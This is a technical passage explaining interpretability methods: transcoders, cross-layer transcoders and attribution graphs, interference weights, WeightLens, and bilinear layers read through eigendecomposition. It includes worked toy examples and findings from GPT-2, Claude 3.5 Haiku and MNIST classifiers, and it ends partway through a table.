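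1. The activation of $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(e_j \cdot x + b_j)$, where $x$ is the input to the later MLP. Since $j$ is active, the ReLU changes nothing, and only $e_j \cdot x$ varies with the input.
2. Leaving normalisation aside, $x$ is the residual stream, a sum of the token embedding and the outputs of all the attention parts and MLPs before it. The earlier MLP, with input $x'$, therefore contributes $e_j \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x')$.
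3. If the earlier transcoder is a good copy of its MLP, this is close to $e_j \cdot \sum_i z_i(x')\,d_i$, plus a constant from the decoder bias.
4. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the contribution of each feature is

$$A_{i \to j} = \underbrace{z_i(x')}_{\text{depends on the input}} \times \underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{input-invariant}}.$$

The dot product $d_i \cdot e_j$ depends only on the transcoders' weights. If it is 0.5, feature $i$ contributes 1.5 to feature $j$ on a prompt where feature $i$'s activation is 3, and nothing on a prompt where feature $i$ is inactive. Input times gradient through the original MLP can't be split into a fixed weight term and an activation that varies with the input, because the gradient also changes with the input.

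Before each MLP, the model normalises the residual stream by dividing it by a number that depends on the input. Dunefsky and colleagues measure this number on the prompt and treat it as a constant. It scales every contribution to $j$ at that token equally, so it does not affect which contributions are largest.

The same algebra applies to the task set at the outset, explaining the amount that one MLP adds along a direction $u$. The transcoder's version of that amount is

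$$u \cdot \mathrm{TC}(x) = \sum_i z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot u) + u \cdot b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The products $d_i \cdot u$ show which features can push the output along $u$, and the encoder vectors and biases of those features show what activates them.

Dunefsky and colleagues call their method "weights-based circuit analysis". The connections do come from weights, but training has fitted those weights to data. For the toy layer, suppose the transcoder's training text contains a negation only when a negative word is expected, so the input $(1, 0)$ never occurs. The transcoder $\mathrm{ReLU}(n)$ then fits the remaining three inputs perfectly. Its weights are as input-invariant as those of $\mathrm{ReLU}(n + b - 1)$, but they don't connect it to $b$, and on $(1, 0)$ it outputs 1 while the layer outputs 0.

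### Reading tokens and following paths

To find out which tokens activate a feature, Dunefsky and colleagues compute its *de-embedding*, $W_E^{\top} e_i$, where the columns of $W_E$ are the model's token embeddings. Each entry measures how much one token's embedding contributes directly to the feature. The calculation doesn't require running the model on any text. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest entries were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to surnames, mainly Polish ones.

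Features can also receive information from earlier tokens through attention heads. A head at token $t$ takes the residual stream $x_s$ at each earlier token $s$, multiplies it by a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$, and weights the result by an attention score. The contribution of token $s$ to feature $j$ at token $t$ is therefore

$$\mathrm{score}(t, s) \times \big(W_{OV}^{\top} e_j\big) \cdot x_s.$$

The vector $W_{OV}^{\top} e_j$ works like a new encoder vector for the earlier token. It doesn't depend on the input, so we can compute its de-embedding or take its dot product with the decoder vectors of earlier features. The attention score does depend on the input, but the method takes it as given, so it can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that token.

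A circuit for one prompt combines many such contributions. The search for it is greedy:

1. Start with one active feature on one token, and compute the contributions of all earlier transcoder features at that token, all attention heads with each source token, and the token embedding.
2. Keep the $N$ largest contributions.
3. Repeat the calculation for whatever produced each of these, which extends every path by one step, and again keep the best $N$ paths.
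4. After a set number of rounds, merge the paths into one graph, counting any shared part only once.

On a fixed prompt, this amounts to input times gradient in a model whose MLPs have been replaced by transcoders, so the arithmetic is much the same as in gradient-based attribution. But each step now passes through a few dozen features instead of thousands of neurons, and each direct connection is based on a fixed weight. The search keeps only the top $N$ contributions, so it can still miss an effect that many small ones produce together.

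### How the first transcoders performed

Transcoders would be of little use if their features were harder to understand than those of SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues drew 50 random features from a transcoder for an MLP in Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE trained on that MLP's inputs. They shuffled the features and judged how easy each was to understand from the passages that activated it most, without knowing which of the two it came from.

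| Judgement | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

A difference of three features in 50 could easily be chance, and the researchers conclude only that the two kinds are about equally interpretable. The gap was larger for features that respond to a single token regardless of context, which made up 16 of the 38 interpretable SAE features but only 6 of the 41 interpretable transcoder features.

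They also compared how well transcoders and SAEs preserve the model's predictions. For GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, they trained several of each with different values of $\lambda$, substituted each one into the model, and measured the next-token loss on the same 3.2 million tokens. With a similar number of active features, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models. This is a good result for transcoders because they have to compute the MLP's output from its input, while an SAE on the MLP's output only has to reconstruct the vector it receives. But they chose the learning rate through a search on transcoders only, so better-tuned SAEs might have matched them. The training and test text both came from OpenWebText, so the comparison does not test unfamiliar inputs.

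### Two case studies in GPT-2 small

If input-invariant connections are informative, an analyst should be able to tell what a feature does without reading the passages that activate it. Dunefsky and colleagues tried this on random features from the ninth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. They let themselves compute activations and circuits on prompts from a dataset, but not see the prompts' tokens.

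For one feature, they picked a prompt that strongly activated it and traced the circuit. At the current token, the main contributions came from first-layer features whose de-embeddings were variants of the semicolon. Attention heads brought in information from earlier tokens, where the contributing features had de-embeddings such as "1973" and "1966" in one position and an opening bracket in another. Another contributing feature had no obvious de-embedding, but its strongest input-invariant connections were to two first-layer features, one for Eastern European surnames and one for English surnames such as "Burnett" and "Hawkins". They guessed that the feature they were tracing responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)". The passages that activated it most did contain such semicolons, for example "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

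The surname step shows what the fixed weights add to patching, because they revealed both connections even though only one surname feature might be active on a given prompt. But the test was not entirely blind, since the prompt's tokens can almost be read from the active first-layer features. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore banned prompt-specific information about those features in six further case studies.

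The other case study returned to the greater-than task, with prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17". The original manual analysis had found that the MLP in layer 10 (counting from zero) was important. Dunefsky and colleagues ran 100 prompts, one for each two-digit start year, and looked at the features in that layer whose activations varied most. Many of the strongest input-invariant connections to these features through one attention head in layer 9 came from first-layer features for two-digit numbers. This is unlikely to be chance, since only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers. The three features that varied most each responded to start years in a certain range, raised the scores of later years and lowered those of earlier ones.

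Dunefsky and colleagues then kept only the $k$ features that varied most, set the others to zero, and did the same with the neurons of the original MLP. With fewer than 24 components, the features performed better on the task than the neurons. Adding the 24th feature caused a sharp drop, and performance recovered once they removed it. This feature raised the scores of all years about equally, which they suggest might explain the damage, although an equal boost alone would leave the relative odds of the years unchanged. A handful of features preserved most of the model's performance, but the full transcoder still fell short of the original MLP. This result supports transcoders as a compact description of the layer. It also shows that a feature can vary a lot across a task's prompts and still harm performance on the task. An analyst who removes such a feature after seeing the drop is no longer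 testing the original explanation.

### Skip transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

One later change makes the copy more accurate. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear path from input to output:

$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the loss no longer needs a sparsity penalty. They trained these skip transcoders on Pythia-160M with 8 billion tokens from the model's training corpus, over a hundred times as many as Dunefsky and colleagues used. The skip path made the transcoders match the MLP more closely without lowering the features' interpretability scores. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), which builds on the design, adds that ordinary transcoders sometimes reconstruct less accurately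 than SAEs and that the skip connection fixes this.

The skip path is a fixed matrix, so it is input-invariant, but it is not sparse, and Paulo and colleagues left its interpretation to future work. It can also change what the features mean. The toy layer equals $n - \mathrm{ReLU}(n - b)$ on all four binary inputs, so a skip transcoder could pass $n$ through the skip path and use its one feature to cancel $n$ when no negative word is expected. The feature would then be active on $(1, 0)$ instead of $(1, 1)$.

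Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, made a larger change. In their cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

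JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training fits all layers together by minimising

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat y^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big),$$

where $y^\ell$ is the true MLP output and $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ contains all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ in layer $\ell$. Since tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature costs little more than a moderately active one.

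A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is meant to shorten circuits. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT replaced this chain with features in layer 1 that write to all the later layers. The average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Shorter paths make the graph easier to read, but if the model does build up the signal layer by layer, the CLT hides that.

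The largest CLT for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of about 21.7%.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues use the CLT to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features produce the model's next token on one prompt. They build it in four steps:

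1. Run the original model on the prompt, and record its attention patterns and the numbers by which its normalisation layers divide.
2. Replace the MLPs with the CLT, hold the recorded quantities fixed, and add an error term wherever the CLT's output differs from the MLP's. The outputs on this prompt now match the original exactly.
3. Compute an edge from each active feature, token embedding and error term to each later feature and to the candidate output tokens.
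4. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the explained behaviour by about 20%.

The weight of an edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ extends the formula of Dunefsky and colleagues:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, e_t.$$

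Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector that the source writes to layer $\ell$, and $J$ describes how the residual stream carries it to the target, directly or through attention heads. The direct path is input-invariant apart from the normalisation scale, while the paths through attention depend on where the heads attended on this prompt.

One of the graphs shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". On one pathway, features for the final digits activate a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which promotes sums ending in 5. A parallel pathway estimates that the sum is around 92. Together they give 95. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of only the features for the final 6. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. The equivalent change for the final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected by the same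 reasoning, so the graph is right about the general structure but not every detail.

The intermediate "6 plus 9" feature follows from the form of a transcoder. Before the threshold, a feature's value is a weighted sum of its inputs. If $F(x, y)$ is that sum for two numbers $x$ and $y$, then

$$F(1, 4) + F(2, 3) = F(1, 3) + F(2, 4).$$

If a feature is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right is too. The feature must then also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so a general "the sum is 5" feature cannot arise in one step. The same limit applies to the toy layer, where one feature can detect that $n$ and $b$ are both present, but not that exactly one of them is.

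Holding attention fixed leaves some graphs nearly empty, because they don't include how attention patterns form. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it.

In May 2025, Anthropic released a library for making these graphs on open models, announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at organizations including Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the work.

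### Interference between features

An attribution graph covers one prompt. For a description that covers all prompts, the obvious approach is to drop the activations and read only the fixed weights. In a CLT, the fixed weight between two features is

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t,$$

which Ameisen and colleagues call a virtual weight. They found that many of the largest virtual weights connect features with no apparent relation. For a feature that promotes the names of games, several of the strongest connections made no sense.

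The reason is that, as in superposition, there are more features than dimensions, so even unrelated features have nonzero dot products. GPT-2 small has a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Two random unit vectors in that space typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$, and among the 24,576 features of one transcoder, the largest dot product with a given target would be around four times that by chance alone. If two features are never active on the same input, training does little to remove a large accidental weight between them. Such weights are called interference weights.

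Ameisen and colleagues correct for them by checking which features are active together. Their preferred score, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), is

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij},$$

where $i$ is the source, $j$ is the target and the averages run over a large body of text. The fraction is the average activation of the source, with more weight on tokens where the target is strongly active. A source with a virtual weight of 2 that is never active together with the target gets a score of 0. A source with a virtual weight of 0.3 and a weighted average activation of 4 gets 1.2. For the game feature, many more of the top connections made sense after this correction.

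This score is high for some connections with tiny virtual weights simply because the features are often active together. It also misses inhibition. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active at the same time, so their connection scores zero even though it matters. The score also depends on the text used for the averages, so it is no longer input-invariant. An alternative is to look only at features from a narrow domain. Among features active on two-digit addition problems, most of the raw virtual weights were interpretable, but choosing the domain also requires data.

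Until recently, the evidence that these weights are noise was indirect. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tested the claim in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They fitted a transcoder to its MLP and wrote out all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in total. They then measured how much individual weights affect the model's predictions and whether removing a weight raises or lowers the loss. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", a continuation that never occurs in the training text. Whenever this weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse. It bypasses the transcoder, so interference can't be merely a product of bad transcoder features.

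Large weights are not always misleading, though. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights promoted Chinese characters and helped the model. Across the whole model, Turner and colleagues could remove the 70% of weights with the least effect on predictions while increasing the loss by only 0.01 nats (a nat is the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms). Even so, an estimated 48% of all the weights were helpful on average, and these far outnumber the original model's parameters. Removing interference therefore makes individual features easier to read, but in this case the remaining circuit was still too large for a person to read in full.

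### Describing features without a dataset

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, deal with interference differently. Their method, WeightLens, uses only the strongest weights and checks each result by running the model on a single token. It describes each transcoder feature by the tokens that activate it, working from the earliest layer to the latest:

1. Compute the feature's de-embedding and keep the tokens whose scores stand out. The threshold is 4 standard deviations above the mean for GPT-2 small, and 4.5 for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The decoder vector gives a similar list of tokens that the feature promotes in the output.
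2. Find earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one, with a threshold of 3 standard deviations, and add the tokens from their descriptions to the list of candidates.
3. Run the model on each candidate token by itself, and keep only those that activate the feature.
4. Merge different forms of the same word. The promoted output tokens are an optional addition, because the method has no way to check them.

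The check in step 3 is essential because, with around 16,000 features in each Gemma transcoder, normally distributed noise would put about 22 features per layer above a threshold of 3 standard deviations. De-embeddings can also be wrong. For a late feature in Gemma that responds to the word "all", the top tokens were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. WeightLens still gets the right answer from step 2, because the feature has a very strong connection from an earlier feature whose de-embedding does list "all", "All" and "ALL".

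After the check, WeightLens had a description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared its descriptions in Gemma with ones that a language model had written from strongly activating passages. They used about 250 features per layer and four automated scores:

| Score | Question | Result for WeightLens |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Can a language model use the description to write text that activates the feature? | Generally higher |
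| Responsiveness | Is the feature more active on text that fits the description than on other text? | Generally higher |
| Purity | Is it active only on text that fits? | Lower |
| Faithfulness | Does changing the feature's activation change the output as described? | Low for all methods |

The low purity suggests that many features also respond to things the token list leaves out. For example, one Gemma feature is active in Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib. An earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to it, but neither word activates it outside such code, so step 3 removes both from the description. The token "receptor" does activate it in isolation, so the description keeps that token but misses the feature's main use.

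In Gemma and Llama, the share of features with a description was highest in the early layers, fell in the middle ones and partly recovered towards the end. Features in the middle layers often depend on particular combinations of tokens, which a list of single tokens can't describe. Where WeightLens found no description, descriptions based on activating passages also tended to score poorly.

For context-dependent features, Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a companion method, CircuitLens, which traces how attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. A language model then describes the pattern. CircuitLens needs example text. Their smaller version used 24 million tokens, and the descriptions were generally better with a larger dataset.

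## Reading a bilinear layer from its weights

One can build a model with MLPs whose weights are readable, instead of training a readable copy of each MLP. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) suggested doing this with bilinear layers, which have no activation function. Pearce and colleagues developed this into a method and tested it on image classifiers and small language models. The method doesn't apply directly to SwiGLU layers.

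### From two projections to an interaction matrix

A bilinear layer without biases computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = P\big((Wx) \odot (Vx)\big).$$

Let $w_a$ and $v_a$ be the rows of $W$ and $V$ that belong to neuron $a$. The neuron's value is the product of two dot products, which we can rearrange:

$$(w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x) = x^{\top}\big(w_a v_a^{\top}\big)\,x = \sum_{i,j} w_{ai}\,v_{aj}\,x_i x_j.$$

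Each neuron's output is therefore a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. The matrix $w_a v_a^{\top}$, which Pearce and colleagues call an interaction matrix, contains the weights. Stacking the matrices of all neurons gives a third-order tensor, a three-dimensional table with entries $b_{aij} = w_{ai} v_{aj}$.

The quantity to explain is again $s_u(x) = u \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x)$ for an output direction $u$. The down projection $P$ and the dot product with $u$ only add up neurons with fixed weights, so we can add up their interaction matrices in the same way:

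$$Q_u = \sum_a (P^{\top} u)_a\; w_a v_a^{\top}, \qquad s_u(x) = x^{\top} Q_u\, x.$$

This holds exactly for every input. The same step would fail in a SwiGLU layer, because a sigmoid factor that changes with $x$ would multiply each neuron's matrix.

Half of the information in $Q_u$ is redundant. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ multiplies $x_i x_j$, and the entry in row $j$ and column $i$ multiplies $x_j x_i$, which is the same number. Only the sum of the two entries matters, so we can replace both with their average and work with the symmetric matrix $Q = \tfrac{1}{2}(Q_u + Q_u^{\top})$. What we discard is an antisymmetric matrix $A$, with $A^{\top} = -A$. It contributes nothing, since $x^{\top} A x$ is a single number, equal to its own transpose, and therefore

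$$x^{\top} A x = x^{\top} A^{\top} x = -\,x^{\top} A x = 0.$$

In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) point out that two bilinear layers compute the same function only if their symmetric matrices agree, so these matrices contain no further redundancy. Layers with different neurons can still have the same $Q$. For example, one layer can compute $n \times b$ with a single neuron, while another computes it by combining the squares from two neurons.

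With 512 input dimensions, $Q$ has 131,328 distinct entries for each output direction, too many to read one by one. But a symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors $q_i$ of length 1, with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, so

$$Q = \sum_i \lambda_i\, q_i q_i^{\top}, \qquad s_u(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i \cdot x)^2.$$

The eigendecomposition replaces the 131,328 pairwise terms with 512 terms, each an eigenvalue times the squared dot product of the input with a single direction $q_i$. A term with a positive eigenvalue can only raise the output, and a term with a negative eigenvalue can only lower it. Because the dot product is squared, $q_i$ and $-q_i$ are interchangeable.

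The full sum is the layer's exact output. Keeping only the terms with the largest absolute eigenvalues gives the best approximation of $Q$ with that many terms, and the dropped eigenvalues bound the error. This error is measured on the matrix, so a direction with a large eigenvalue may still matter little in practice if the model's activations rarely point along it. We can't tell how often they do from this layer's weights alone.

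### The toy layer, exactly

The toy layer $f(n, b) = n \times b$ is a single bilinear neuron with $w = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$. Its interaction matrix and the symmetric version are

$$w v^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac{1}{2} \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are $+\tfrac{1}{2}$, with eigenvector $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, with eigenvector $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. The output is therefore

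$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\tfrac{n+b}{\sqrt 2}\Big)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\tfrac{n-b}{\sqrt 2}\Big)^2 = \tfrac{(n+b)^2}{4} - \tfrac{(n-b)^2}{4} = n \times b.$$

| $n$ | $b$ | Positive term | Negative term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

A single input activates both terms equally, and they cancel. When both inputs are present, the negative term is zero and the positive one remains. The one-feature transcoder got the case in the last row wrong.

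For this layer, the matrix is easier to read than its eigenvectors. The zeros on the diagonal mean that neither input contributes by itself, and the halves off the diagonal mean that the two contribute through their product. The eigenvectors are the sum and difference of $n$ and $b$, so each one mixes the two concepts we started with.

Input times gradient gave a total of 2 for an output of 1 because the gradient of $x^{\top} Q x$ is $2Qx$. Multiplying this by the input and summing always gives $2x^{\top} Q x$, twice the output. Unlike the gradient, the matrix $Q$ doesn't depend on $x$.

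### Biases

To represent the averaging layer $g(n, b) = (n + b)/2$ exactly, a bilinear layer needs biases. A layer with biases has hidden values $(Wx + b_1) \odot (Vx + b_2)$, and Pearce and colleagues reduce this to the earlier case by appending a constant 1 to the input and a column to each matrix:

$$x' = \begin{pmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = [\,W \;\; b_1\,], \qquad V' = [\,V \;\; b_2\,].$$

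The formula in their paper has $b_2$ in both matrices. This must be a misprint, since it would give $(Wx + b_2) \odot (Vx + b_2)$. In their earlier workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues label the extra column of $W$ as that matrix's own bias, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also give each matrix its own column.

Multiplying out the brackets shows what the biases do:

$$(Wx) \odot (Vx) \;+\; \big(b_2 \odot Wx + b_1 \odot Vx\big) \;+\; b_1 \odot b_2.$$

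The first part contains the pairwise interactions, the second is linear in the input and the third is constant. In the averaging layer's enlarged $Q$, the entries linking $n$ and $b$ to the constant are each one quarter and the entry between $n$ and $b$ is zero, so we can tell from the weights that the layer averages $n$ and $b$ instead of multiplying them.

Without biases, the layer has to use squares to approximate a linear relation. For example, $n^2/2 + b^2/2$ equals the average of $n$ and $b$ on all four binary inputs but gives 0.25 instead of 0.5 at $(0.5, 0.5)$. Pearce and colleagues report that training often produces such quadratic approximations even when biases are available. They left biases out of most of their models because this did not harm performance.

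### What the analyst already knows

How one uses the tensor depends on which features are available beforehand. Suppose SAEs have supplied features for both sides of the MLP, and write the input as $x \approx \sum_j z_j f_j$, where $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $z_j$ its activation. Then

$$s_u(x) \approx \sum_{j,k} z_j z_k\,\big(f_j^{\top} Q f_k\big).$$

The number in brackets is a fixed weight from a pair of input features to an output, whereas each fixed weight in a transcoder connects one feature to one other. A feature can also pair with itself. To explain an SAE feature on the output side, Pearce and colleagues use its encoder vector as $u$, because the dot product of that vector with the layer's output determines whether the feature activates. Their SAEs allow 30 active features per token, so at most 465 pairs can contribute each time.

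If only output directions are known, the eigendecomposition finds the input directions that matter for each. *Bilinear Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024), a short summary of the work, adds that one can subtract one interaction matrix from another and decompose the difference to find out, for example, why the layer favours "good" over "bad".

An analyst with no features at all can use a higher-order singular value decomposition (HOSVD). After multiplying $P$ into the tensor, one flattens its two input dimensions into one, so that it becomes an ordinary matrix with one row per output dimension and one column per pair of inputs. A standard singular value decomposition then gives

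$$\mathbf{B} = \sum_i \sigma_i\; u^{(i)} \otimes Q^{(i)},$$

where $\sigma_i$ measures the importance of the output direction $u^{(i)}$, and $Q^{(i)}$ is an interaction matrix that one can decompose into eigenvectors as before. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the most important output direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal one, mainly 5. The second depended on the orientation of the top stroke. Less important directions were harder to describe, and Pearce and colleagues say that the results for this model were not much more interpretable than those from decomposing each digit separately.

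### Digits and clothing

Most of the image experiments use a classifier with a linear embedding of the pixels, one bilinear layer and a linear readout. Pearce and colleagues trained it on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The readout's direction for each class serves as an output direction, so the analysis needs no SAE. The embedding weights map each eigenvector back to a picture with positive and negative regions. An image has a large squared dot product with the eigenvector if it overlaps strongly with either kind of region, but not if it overlaps equally with both.

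For the digit 5, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues are far from zero, and the largest are 0.14 and −0.18. The first two eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues detect the horizontal top stroke in two positions, and the next two detect the bottom part of the digit. Those with negative eigenvalues respond to evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right. For clothing, the leading eigenvectors detect edges, for instance at the gap between trouser legs. Pearce and colleagues interpreted the eigenvector images by eye.

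The same eigenvectors can explain why the model misclassifies a particular image. It classified one handwritten 2 as a 7 because the digit's flat top and steep diagonal matched the leading eigenvector for 7 better than they matched the curved strokes in the eigenvectors for 2.

Training affects how readable the eigenvectors are. Without regularisation, they put a lot of weight on pixels near the edge of the image that are almost never active, a sign of overfitting. Adding random noise to the training images removed these artefacts and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. A moderate amount of noise also raised test accuracy from 97.6% to 98.1%, while the largest amount lowered it to 97.2%. The paper's main text says that noise leaves fewer important eigenvectors, but the appendix contradicts this, reporting that noise increases their number and that weight decay, a penalty on large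 weights, reduces it.

A few eigenvectors are enough to classify digits. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues used a model with 300 dimensions, which gives 300 eigenvectors per digit. They kept ten for each digit and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

They also found that the leading eigenvectors of separately trained models of the same size had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 (1 would mean the same direction), and that larger models were more consistent. SAE features often fail to recur when researchers retrain the SAE on the same model, but that result is not directly comparable, because here the classifier itself was retrained. An eigendecomposition has no random starting point, so repeating it on the same weights gives the same eigenvectors, unless some eigenvalues are equal. Small image classifiers may also be more consistent than language models.

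#### Recovering a known rule

In these experiments nobody knew beforehand what the model had learned. For a test with a known answer, Pearce and colleagues used a public challenge by Stephen Casper, in which contestants had to work out how an image classifier labels MNIST digits. The classifier's hidden rule is to answer "True" if the image resembles a particular picture of a 1 or its negative, and "False" otherwise. Contestants who solved the original challenge had needed the dataset and a hint.

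The method does not work on the challenge's original network, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model, with biases, on the same task. They decomposed the difference between the "True" and "False" outputs. The largest eigenvalue in absolute size was 0.19 and the next largest was 0.04. The leading eigenvector showed the target picture in its positive regions and the negative of the picture in its negative regions, which is the task's labelling rule. The smaller eigenvectors seemed to fit quirks of the training data and disappeared with more regularisation.

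This is a clear success, but the task suits the method unusually well. One squared dot product computes almost exactly "similar to the target or to its negative", so a bilinear layer can implement the rule with a single eigenvector. A rule that needs many overlapping directions would be a harder test.

#### Adversarial masks

The eigenvectors can also be used to change the model's answers. Pearce and colleagues used them to build adversarial masks without training anything or running the model. These masks are patterns that one adds to any image to make the model classify it as a chosen digit.

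The obvious mask for a 3 is a leading eigenvector for 3, but eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so this would also activate other digits. They therefore took the top ten positive eigenvectors and computed the pseudoinverse of the matrix that contains them. This gives a mask $m_i$ for each eigenvector $q_i$, with

$$q_j \cdot m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j = i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

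Adding $m_i$ to an image changes its dot product with $q_i$ but not with the other nine vectors. The masks for 3 lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and the model more often answered "3". They worked even though the model had been trained with noise, and the mask did not look like a 3.

For a model trained without noise, the mask still worked when it was restricted to pixels at the edge of the image that are active in fewer than 1% of examples. An attribution method would rarely give these pixels a high score, because it scores a pixel by what it contributes on the chosen images, but their weights are immediately visible in the eigenvectors. This supports reading weights when unfamiliar inputs matter, at least in a one-layer image classifier.

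### The negation circuit and other language features

In a one-layer language model, one can read interactions between tokens from the weights. A token's embedding reaches the MLP either directly or through an attention head, which multiplies it by a fixed matrix. For any output token, the interaction matrix gives a weight for each pair of an earlier token and the current token. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues did this with the quotation mark as the output token, in a model trained on children's stories. For one attention head, 99 of the 100 largest weights were for pairs of a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", and a comma or colon.

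In deeper models, the MLP's inputs and outputs correspond less directly to tokens, so Pearce and colleagues used SAE features instead. Their main example is a negation circuit in the six-layer model with 33 million parameters, and the toy layer is based on this circuit. Its output feature, which they call "not-good", promotes positive words after a negation. A "not-bad" feature, which promotes negative words, points in almost the opposite direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

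The largest interactions for "not-good" are between negation features and features for negative words. Neither kind interacts much with itself, which was also true in the toy layer. One feature that promotes positive words has interactions of the opposite sign.

The eigenvalues also resemble those of the toy layer, with two standing out from the rest, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so the two terms nearly cancel. If a negation feature is also active, the positive eigenvector responds much more strongly.

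The approximation from these two eigenvectors is good but far from complete. Its correlation with the feature's true activation is 0.66, or 0.76 on tokens where the feature is active. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear fit to the approximation accounts for about 44% and 58% of the variance, respectively.

Pearce and colleagues checked whether features they had not cherry-picked are this simple by approximating many SAE output features in three models: the story model and two models trained on web text, with 162 and 335 million parameters. With one eigenvector per feature, the average correlation was around 0.65, and it rose steadily as they added more. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75. These figures cover only tokens on which the feature is active. The correlation was generally lower on other tokens, so the approximations predict how strongly a feature is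 active better than they predict whether it is active.

The results also depend heavily on the SAE. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same MLP in the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before:

| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Mean correlation with two eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
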